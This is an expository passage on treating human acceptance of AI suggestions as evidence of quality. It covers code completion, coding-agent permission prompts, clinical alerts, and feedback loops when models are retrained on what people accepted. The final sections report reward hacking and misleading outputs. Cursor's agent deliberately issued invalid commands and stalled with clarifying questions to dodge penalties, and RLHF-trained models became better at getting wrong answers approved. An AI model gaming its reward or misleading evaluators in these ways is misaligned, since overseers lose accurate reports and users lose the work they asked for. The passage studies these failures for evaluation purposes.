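Both patterns appeared among the clinicians. Most of their errors were careless one-offs that a vote would have removed. But a vote would have kept one convincing error. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software proposed the entry "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as a kind of mental perseverance. Ten clinicians accepted it, a majority of those who saw it.

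Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, showed how systematic errors can determine which of two programs looks better. They used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Trained annotators produced three sets of answers for the same 360 sentences, one by correcting Turbo's output, one by correcting RBG's and one by reviewing another person's work. The researchers then scored both parsers against each set.

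| Answers used for scoring | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made by people from scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human answers, but each clearly beat the other when the standard was its own corrected output. Random mistakes by the annotators would not have favoured whichever parser's output had been corrected. Judges who did not know where the answers came from preferred the human ones in roughly 57% to 64% of disagreements, so the corrected answers were worse as well as biased.

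Language models have a similar effect on groups of annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers, in which five people labeled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. The workers chose from 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three of the five selected it. When workers saw no suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the labels. Telling workers that the labels came from an AI didn't prevent the increase.

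Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of majority answers using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided answers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Its labels were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the answers used to grade it. The suggestions made workers more confident but did not save any time.

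GPT-4's labels also changed what the data seemed to show. By majority vote, unaided annotators found only 4 excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who had seen GPT-4's labels found 19. A researcher might draw different conclusions about New Yorkers from the two sets of labels.

It is harder to say which set was better, because the themes are matters of interpretation and unaided workers often disagreed about them. Someone choosing among 20 themes could easily overlook one that applies, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have improved the labels. Even so, nobody could use the assisted labels to measure how good GPT-4 was.

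An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, had 54 online workers sort customers' questions into 21 categories. Some worked alone, while others had an assistant that listed the five most likely categories. Workers with an assistant were 6% more accurate. Whether the assistant's first choice was right 44% or 59% of the time made no significant difference. The researchers inferred that people were unlikely to rely too much on the assistant.

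The experiment had only 54 people in three groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and the paper does not report how often workers followed wrong suggestions. But the design may have helped, because a worker who sees five options has to choose between them instead of simply approving one. The workers had also practised on 21 questions and learned after each one whether they were right.

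*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses a similar idea for historical documents. Reviewers see two conflicting machine outputs, which the paper argues will reduce the influence of any single suggestion. This can only help where the machines disagree. Berzak's two parsers gave the same answer for 87% of words, but each matched the human answers on only about 82%, so on at least 5% of words they agreed with each other and differed from the people. A reviewer who saw only conflicts would never look at those words. Some of the parsers' shared answers may have been right, since the judges only slightly preferred the human version when annotators had approved an answer that both parsers gave.

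## Acceptance records from assistants in use

The researchers in the experiments above knew which suggestions were wrong. Companies that run assistants have far more data but usually lack this information. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) used four weeks of logs from 2,047 programmers who accepted about a million of the about 3.8 million suggestions GitHub Copilot showed them. The logs also tracked how much of each accepted suggestion was still in the file between 30 seconds and ten minutes later, but not whether the code was right.

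With this many clicks, a company can measure its accept rate to a fraction of a percentage point, but it can't determine the right-acceptance rate a or the wrong-acceptance rate b by collecting more.

### Acceptance and feeling productive

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub studied which usage figures correlated with productivity. They asked the programmers to rate 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and averaged the ratings into a score. The accept rate had the strongest correlation with this score, at 0.24. Finer measures had weaker correlations, and the share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had none.

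Their explanation was that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites it. This supports treating the accept rate as a measure of usefulness, but it also implies that a wrong suggestion can count as a success. They recommended the accept rate for coarse monitoring, such as comparing small changes to a model, and advised against making it the only criterion of quality. They pointed out that a programmer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions would probably not be especially productive.

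A correlation of 0.24 means the accept rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the scores. Later work has sometimes made the finding sound stronger. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites it as evidence that the accept rate "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity.

Perceived productivity is a poor guide to correctness. Programmers can be wrong about their own speed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Even programmers who are right about their speed may be unaware of a bug in their code. The survey item closest to a question about errors was a statement that code written with Copilot was better than code written without it, which programmers could judge from a general impression.

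Programmers reject most completions, and nobody takes this to mean that most completions are wrong. The average acceptance rate was 27% in the GitHub study, and Ziegler and colleagues cite a rate of 10% for another product, IntelliCode Compose. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) mentions a rate of about one-third at ZoomInfo. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that such differences come from the kind of completion offered or the interface design.

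The rate also varies for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Copilot users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. The time itself had little effect, but people who code mainly on weekdays accept fewer suggestions, and people accept more at the times when they usually code. The 2.3-point difference matters because, if the gap between a and b were 20 points, the error rate would have to rise by more than 11 points to produce it.

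Acceptance also depends on habit. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted a large share of earlier ones. They also tended to go to people using older versions of the editor, though an older editor is unlikely to have made the suggestions more accurate.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 55 students in a first-year programming course write a program with an assistant that occasionally made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as lowering a counter that should go up. The students who pressed Tab to accept suggestions most often accepted far more of these errors (a correlation of 0.73) and did no better on the task. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept nearly all the errors. This is also why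 ranking teams by accept rate is a problem, since the team at the top may be the one that checks suggestions least.

In the same experiment, the accept rate depended heavily on how acceptance was defined. Students saw about 73 suggestions each. On average, they pressed Tab and left the suggestion unchanged 17.1 times, and pressed Tab and immediately edited it 17.7 times. Counting only the unchanged suggestions as accepted gives an accept rate of about 23%, and including the edited ones raises it to about 48%.

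### Suggestions that stay in the code

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible accept rate. This could favour many short, simple suggestions, and users said the product didn't meet their needs, so the company now also optimises for accepted and retained characters. Others in the industry also give the accept rate less weight than before. Laura Tacho of the software company DX told LeadDev that the measure was helpful when nobody knew whether coding assistants were useful, but that it should no longer be "front and center".

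GitHub reports that one new model raised accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the accept rate by 12%. The new model's suggestions also appeared with 35% less delay, which may have raised both figures regardless of quality, because a programmer can't accept a suggestion that arrives after she has typed the line.

GitHub's build-and-test results come closer to measuring correctness than its other measures. They catch mistakes such as a model writing "dataet" for "dataset". GitHub gets these results before release, on projects that already have good tests. The measures it names for the released product, such as retained characters, accept rate and delay, describe what programmers do and how fast the software responds.

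Retention is still a better measure than acceptance, because it excludes suggestions that programmers soon regret accepting, while an accept rate counts them the same as any other. In the 2022 data, the average user left 64% of accepted suggestions untouched for 30 seconds and only 46% for ten minutes.

As with the drafts that doctors edited, though, the size of an edit doesn't show whether it corrected an error. Ziegler and colleagues also counted suggestions as "mostly unchanged" if the programmer altered less than a third of the text, and 76% met this standard after ten minutes. A typical suggestion would still count as mostly unchanged if the programmer changed "<" to "<=" to fix a serious bug.

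Retention also still counts errors that nobody notices. Of every 1,000 suggestions, operators of the hypothetical Assistant 1 accepted 840, including 30 wrong ones, while operators of Assistant 2 accepted 880, including 160 wrong ones. Suppose that within ten minutes operators notice and delete half of Assistant 1's accepted errors, but only a tenth of Assistant 2's, which are more plausible. That leaves 825 suggestions from Assistant 1 and 864 from Assistant 2. Assistant 2 still looks better, and would unless operators deleted more than about a third of its accepted errors.

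A company could wait longer. Participants in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) eventually changed 74% of the code a language model wrote for them, and the code stayed unchanged for about 15 days on average. A ten-minute window would miss most of these changes. But later changes are weaker evidence of an error, because people more often make them when the project needs something new.

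Studies of coding agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, have followed code for months. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines that 215 open-source projects had accepted, and found that people did not modify the agents' lines sooner than human-written ones. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the comparison in 88 ways. The result for an agent called Devin depended on whether each line counted as independent evidence. When it did, people modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. This fell to 3 of 22 after accounting for the tendency of lines in one project to change together.

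Rahman and colleagues also discuss a study by Xia and Miller, who found that agents' code survived about as long as human code, but developers made bug-fixing changes to it at a rate about 49% higher. This result is more worrying for retention as a measure because, if it is right, code can be retained equally well and still contain more errors. Rahman and colleagues found that the result depends on how researchers decide which changes are bug fixes, so it needs confirmation.

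### Permission prompts

Coding agents also ask their users for permission, typically before running a command or changing a file. A wrong suggestion here is an action the user should not allow. Measuring retention doesn't help much, because an action such as deleting the wrong folder does damage at once.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This gap alone doesn't show that they approve commands carelessly. People can dislike a plan for many reasons, and most commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges.

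Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, which makes b 86.4%.

The accept-rate formula shows how little such failures would change the accept rate in a log. For illustration, the table uses an assumed user approval rate of 98% for harmless requests.

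| Share of prompts that are dangerous | Accept rate if users stop every dangerous one (b = 0%) | If they stop half (b = 50%) | If they do as the testers did (b = 86.4%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 88.2% | 93.2% | 96.8% |

When 1% of prompts are dangerous, the accept rates of users who catch every dangerous prompt and users who miss most of them differ by less than one percentage point. The reported 97% would fit either group. If the share of dangerous prompts then rose tenfold, the accept rate would drop by only 1.1 points for users who behaved like the testers, but by more than four points for users who stopped half of the dangerous commands.

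For real users, b could well be lower than 86.4%. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may approve a command when nothing of their own is at risk that they would stop on their own computer. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that would have users approve fewer actions one by one, so it had an interest in showing that such approvals work badly.

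People did considerably better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 34 people without software backgrounds to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant during a day of travel. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others.

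The 40% is an average of very different rates. In 21% of cases, participants allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, and in 88% they allowed it to phone the airport to confirm the flight. Some may have wanted the phone call, so this value of b may include preferences as well as errors. Participants also saw a plain-language description of each action, which coding agents don't always provide.

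Logs of permission prompts leave out actions that users allow without being asked, so the 97% covers only the prompts that people still answer. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have created rules that let Claude Code run practically any command.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, but part of it may arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

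Some users say they have become less careful about approving requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee felt that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

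They also cite an earlier approval rate of 93% in Claude Code. The rise to 97% could mean that users were paying less attention, that the agent was making better requests, or that it was asking about different things. The two percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. A company therefore can't assume that its most careful code reviewers also give the most informative approvals.

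Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents didn't seem to review agents' actions more carefully either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

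Some requests are hard to judge even for an alert user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Fewer prompts would not make this request easier to judge. Anthropic's dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, though, so uninformative prompts are a less likely explanation for its result.

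Yan's experiment also suggests that showing people fewer prompts may not restore their attention. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, another 35 participants first set a rule to always allow it, always forbid it, or have the assistant ask each time. They mostly chose to have it ask. They averaged about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who decided on every action, yet 60% of the unnecessary actions went ahead. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, so the groups may have differed from the start.

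It's fair to object to judging oversight by approval clicks, because people also supervise agents in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. They may be paying attention to the work as a whole and treating the approval prompts as a formality.

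This kind of supervision seems better suited to keeping an agent on task than to stopping dangerous commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. To stop such a command, a developer also has to interrupt before it finishes.

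### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software has long had the opposite problem, because doctors reject most of its warnings about prescriptions. They usually *override* a warning, meaning they dismiss it and carry on. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. Such rates might suggest that the doctors are reckless or that the software is useless.

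The same paper describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. Doctors at such a centre who read every alert, overrode the 44 that don't matter and followed the 4 that do would have an accept rate of about 8%. Doctors who overrode 92% of alerts without reading them would have the same accept rate but miss nearly all the important warnings.

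Checking whether the overrides were justified would not necessarily expose the ones made without reading the alert. Since 92% of the alerts were insignificant, about 92% of those overrides would turn out to be justified. Reviewers have to check separately what share of the important alerts the doctors overrode.

Doctors can also move from one group to the other. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm. This resembles approval fatigue, except that clinicians automatically reject the alerts instead of approving them.

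The medical centre redesigned its system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. The redesign probably helped the doctors, but the improved acceptance isn't evidence that they became more attentive. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, the careful group's accept rate would rise from about 8% to 32% without any change in how its members made decisions.

Dismissing an alert is the right response when it appears at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home, but can appear before the pharmacists have finished their part of the process.

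A clinician who overrides an alert may not disagree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6%) and had to select a reason each time. In 88% of the overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient, all of which are compatible with the alert being right. Some clinicians may have chosen whichever reason closed the window fastest. If so, the reasons are weak evidence of what they thought, but the overrides still don't show that the alert was wrong.

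Acceptance also varies with the doctor's specialty and the patient's drug history. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, software warned doctors when a patient's genes slowed the breakdown of certain painkillers. Emergency doctors accepted 96% of these alerts and rheumatologists 43%. Doctors accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and about 96%, calculated from the published counts, for patients who had not.

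A doctor may have a good reason to prescribe a drug again, such as knowing that the patient has tolerated it for years, or she may be renewing the prescription out of habit. The log contains the same override in both cases. The hospital's overall accept rate would also rise just from its emergency department seeing more patients.

### Drafted replies that clinicians don't use

Clinicians who get AI-written drafts of replies to patients also leave most of them unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found rates of use between 12% and 36% in hospital trials. Here too, the rate depends on what counts as use. At one site, physicians used 17.5% of the drafts, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with few or no edits.

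The staff at that site then revised the language model's instructions. Afterwards, physicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but did not use more drafts. The rate of use later doubled to 35.8% in a follow-up period, when 17 nurses joined the trial. Other things may have changed too, but the rate appears to have depended more on who was using the drafts than on how good they were.

Low use of AI drafts is weak evidence that they are poor. In another study in the review, 16 primary care physicians rated the information in AI drafts about as highly as that in health professionals' replies, and judged a similar share usable. A clinician may ignore a sound draft because typing two lines is quicker than reading ten, or because she would rather phone the patient.

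In a simulation with cancer patients' messages, about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose the same were true at a hospital where clinicians used 20% of drafts. Even if clinicians used none of the dangerous drafts, 73 of every 80 unused drafts would not be dangerous, so a developer who labelled all unused drafts as dangerous would be wrong at least 91% of the time. The used drafts would not be reliable examples of safe replies either, since the physicians in Biro's simulation often sent flawed drafts unedited.

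## Training models on what people accepted

When a developer uses acceptances as training labels, the next model learns accepted errors as if they were facts. Using acceptances as rewards pushes the model towards whatever people accept, including new kinds of error that look right.

### Retraining on confirmed errors

Suppose a hospital uses a program that flags scans as showing disease, and retrains it every year on the previous year's records. The first program learned from clean labels and wrongly flags ε = 5% of healthy patients. Clinicians confirm b = 60% of these false flags, so the record lists 3% of healthy patients as ill. The next program flags the kinds of healthy case that clinicians confirmed, and makes fresh mistakes on 5% of the rest. If f is one program's false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags), the next program's rate is:

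f′ = b·f + (1 − b·f)·ε

For the second program this gives 3% plus 5% of the remaining 97%, or about 7.9%.

| Program | Healthy patients it flags | Healthy patients recorded as ill | False-positive rate measured against the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Second | 7.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Third | 9.5% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| Fourth | 10.4% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| In the long run | 11.6% | 7.0% | 5.0% |

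The last column shows the rate the hospital would measure if it scored each program against the diagnoses that clinicians recorded while using it. With the first program, clinicians rejected flags on 2% of healthy patients and recorded 97% of healthy patients as healthy, so the measured rate is 2 out of 97, or 2.1%. The measured rate is always less than half the true one. By the time the program flags 11.6% of healthy patients, the measured rate has reached 5%, which is what a clean test of the first program would have given. A manager who compared those two figures would conclude that nothing had changed.

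Setting aside part of each year's record as a test set doesn't help. Each new program makes new mistakes on 5% of the patients the record lists as healthy, so the test shows a 5% error rate every year.

The long-run rate is ε/(1 − b(1 − ε)), which depends heavily on b, the share of false flags that clinicians confirm. If they confirm 20%, the rate settles at 6.2%. If they confirm 90%, it settles at 34%, and if they confirm all of them, the program eventually flags every healthy patient.

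Several assumptions behind these figures are pessimistic. Each program trains only on the latest year's records, with none of the original clean labels, and reproduces every confirmed kind of error perfectly. Nobody corrects the record later, although in practice a biopsy would expose some false alarms. The example also assumes that clinicians never call an unflagged healthy patient ill, and that the rate of new mistakes stays the same.

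The assumption that clinicians judge every flag afresh is optimistic. It gives a kind of error that they confirmed last year only a 60% chance of getting past them this year. If they always confirmed a kind of error that they had confirmed once, the rate would rise from 5% to 7.9%, 10.6% and 13.3%, and keep rising.

### A simulation with intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a similar process with real patient data. They trained models to predict deaths using the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. If doctors believe a wrong prediction of death, they may give the patient painkillers and comfort instead of treatment. The patient may then die, which makes the wrong prediction look correct in the record. A wrong prediction of survival doesn't alter the record in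 this way, because a patient who would have died despite treatment still dies.

The researchers gave a model the patients' data in batches. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed that patient's label to death with a fixed probability. This probability represented the clinicians' trust in the model and corresponds to b. They then retrained the model and reset its alarm threshold to target a chosen false-positive rate, usually 20%, and measured the actual false-positive rate on patients whose labels they had left unchanged.

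With full trust, the false-positive rate grew uncontrollably, as the formula above predicts when b is 100%. Trust levels between 50% and 90% slowed the rise. In another version, trust fell as the model's false-positive rate rose, which helped with an XGBoost model but not with a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose as it retrained, so it produced fewer false positives on the original data. The simulated clinicians therefore trusted it more while it got worse on new patients. Real clinicians would have even less information for judging the model, because the simulated ones based their trust on uncorrupted labels.

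The damage did not show up in a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC measures how well a model ranks patients who died above those who survived, regardless of the alarm threshold. For one simple model, the AUC stayed level while the false-positive rate kept rising, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order but raised the alarm for more and more of them.

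Hospitals can't avoid the problem just by not updating a model. A random forest that nobody updated after 1997 did much worse over the following years than one retrained on clean labels, though better than one retrained on labels that its own predictions had altered. Retraining only on the most recent year, which earlier research had recommended for adapting quickly to change, was among the worst choices. Keeping all the old data in the training set slowed the damage, because the original labels were still correct.

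To detect the loop, Adam and colleagues also propose that a hospital check, after it starts using a model, whether the model flags a significantly larger share of recorded deaths than before. On a dashboard, the same change would look like an improvement in sensitivity. The test works best when the model has plenty of clean training data, which slows the loop. With 1,000 original patients and a false-positive rate of 5%, detecting the loop took 440 new patients, and the rate had barely changed by then. With only 100 original patients, it took 40 new ones, but the rate had already reached 25%.

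The best remedy they tried was to drop every new patient the model had flagged before retraining. This worked almost as well as removing exactly the mislabelled patients, which would require knowing the true labels. Dropping a random selection of the surplus deaths was nearly as good, but dropping those the model had been least confident about did worse than choosing at random. Dropping every flagged patient may work this well only on this data, since it improved the AUC even without a feedback loop. It also discards every flag that clinicians confirmed, rightly or wrongly, which is a serious drawback for anyone hoping to learn from acceptances.

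The researchers describe their simulation as a worst case. In intensive care, a wrong prediction becomes a label only if it contributes to a patient's death, which must be rare, but in a radiology archive a radiologist only has to confirm the wrong category. The simulation therefore seems to describe confirmed diagnoses better than the intensive-care wards its data came from.

### When a correct warning prevents the outcome

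A model's correct predictions can also distort the data it is later trained on. When doctors act on a correct warning and the patient survives, the record links a dangerous set of test results with survival. A model retrained on enough of these records will underestimate the risk to similar patients. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) examined this effect in simulations with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems.

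Even a few such cases can degrade a retrained model. The researchers set a model to catch 90% of intensive-care deaths and assumed that 5% of its correct warnings saved a patient. After one round of retraining, its specificity fell from 44% to 27%. Deaths had become harder to tell from survivals in the data, so the model raised many more false alarms to catch 90% of them.

Acting on one model's warnings also made other models worse. When doctors used a model that warned of kidney injury, some patients who would have died of its complications survived, and a new model for predicting deaths was trained on their records. If half of the correct kidney warnings prevented the injury, the new model's specificity was 54%, compared with 63% when doctors didn't use the kidney model.

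*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls it a *model feedback loop* when a model's training data depends on decisions based on its earlier predictions, and an *outcome feedback loop* when those decisions change the outcome itself. The two loops distort an evaluation in opposite directions. When someone confirms a model's misdiagnosis, the false record matches the prediction and the model looks better than it is. If a model's warning helps prevent a death, the record of survival is true but contradicts the prediction, so scoring the model against outcomes would count that patient as a false alarm. Survival is an objective fact, but it isn't an independent outcome in the sense used here if the model's warning helped bring it about.

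Vaid and colleagues tried giving the retrained model data on which patients had received treatment because of a prediction, and also tried leaving those patients out. Neither method fully restored the model's performance, and both require hospitals to record which predictions doctors acted on. A hospital could instead withhold the model from some patients to observe outcomes without it, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that ethics, regulation and clinical practice can rule this out.

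Programs that only identify a condition the patient already has don't have this problem, because treatment can't change a past diagnosis. For mammogram categories and similar labels, the main danger is still that clinicians confirm the program's mistakes.

### Acceptance as a reward

Saved labels affect a model only when someone retrains it, perhaps once a year. Rewards can change it much sooner. Tab, an assistant made by the code editor company Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day. When Jackson and colleagues described its training, releasing a new version and collecting programmers' responses for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours.

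In their simplified reward of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is p, its average reward is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. The company can change the threshold by changing the rewards. For example, a reward of 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection would set it at 40%.

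The suggestion's correctness affects this calculation only if it changes the chance of acceptance. The following acceptance rates are invented, and the two for wrong suggestions are those of the hypothetical Assistants 1 and 2.

| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and looks right | 90% | 0.65 |
| Wrong but looks right | 80% | 0.55 |
| Wrong and looks odd | 30% | 0.05 |
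| Correct but looks odd | 20% | −0.05 |

A model trained on this reward would learn to show even wrong suggestions that look odd, because programmers accept slightly more than a quarter of them. It would also learn to hold back correct suggestions that look unfamiliar.

The reward favours accuracy as long as people accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, but it also favours plausible errors. For Assistant 1, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% would raise the average reward by 0.03, and so would making its errors convincing enough to raise b from 30% to 60%. Which of these happens in training probably depends on which is easier for the model to learn, and the developer can't tell from the reward which one occurred.

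Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, so the main benefit was having far fewer to reject. This helps people who dislike interruptions and is what the reward was designed to achieve, but it isn't evidence that the accepted code contained fewer bugs.

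Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there, but neither addition concerns correctness. As with a phone keyboard, the omission may hardly matter for a short completion of something the programmer already had in mind. It matters more for a long block of code that she hasn't thought through. She accepts the block within seconds, and her acceptance can influence a new model the same day, while a bug in the code may take weeks to appear.

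### What Cursor's agent learned to exploit

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, but they are based on more than whether users clicked to accept an edit.

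During training, the agent also learned two forms of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend. To read a file or run a command, the agent has to issue an instruction in the right format. Cursor originally left examples with invalid instructions out of the training data. The agent learned to issue an invalid instruction on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid instructions as failures.

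In the other exploit, which was harder to spot, the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so it could avoid losing points for a bad edit by making none. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and write the code. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

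Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain. That is a fair point about both of these exploits, which left users with no code, but it is less convincing for errors that users don't notice. The exploits a company finds this way will probably be those that annoy users or change a metric it already tracks.

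### An experiment on training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used tasks with known answers to test whether training for approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually train one model to imitate people's judgements, then reward another model for outputs that the first one rates highly.

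In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and one based on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

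People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
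| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns show the wrong-acceptance rate b only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in problem difficulty can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used their full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

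Training had made errors in the outputs harder to find. Before training, arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One evaluator had full confidence in a program that passed four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the complete set.

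The researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. Anyone choosing between the two training methods by approval rate would have picked the one that made people worse at judging.

### What later work found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found serious problems in the question task. The reward model never received the text the questions were about. The model answering the questions received only the beginning, which wasn't enough to determine the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, so training could only teach it to make its answers sound right.

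They repeated the training with the general-preference reward, a newer language model and the complete texts. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance with two answers, to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. Reward hacking was also absent when they kept the newer model but cut the texts short again, although accuracy then hardly rose above chance. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up.

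They did not repeat the human evaluation and reran only one of the three versions. The programming version had some of the same faults, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. But *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if these faults explained most of the programming result.

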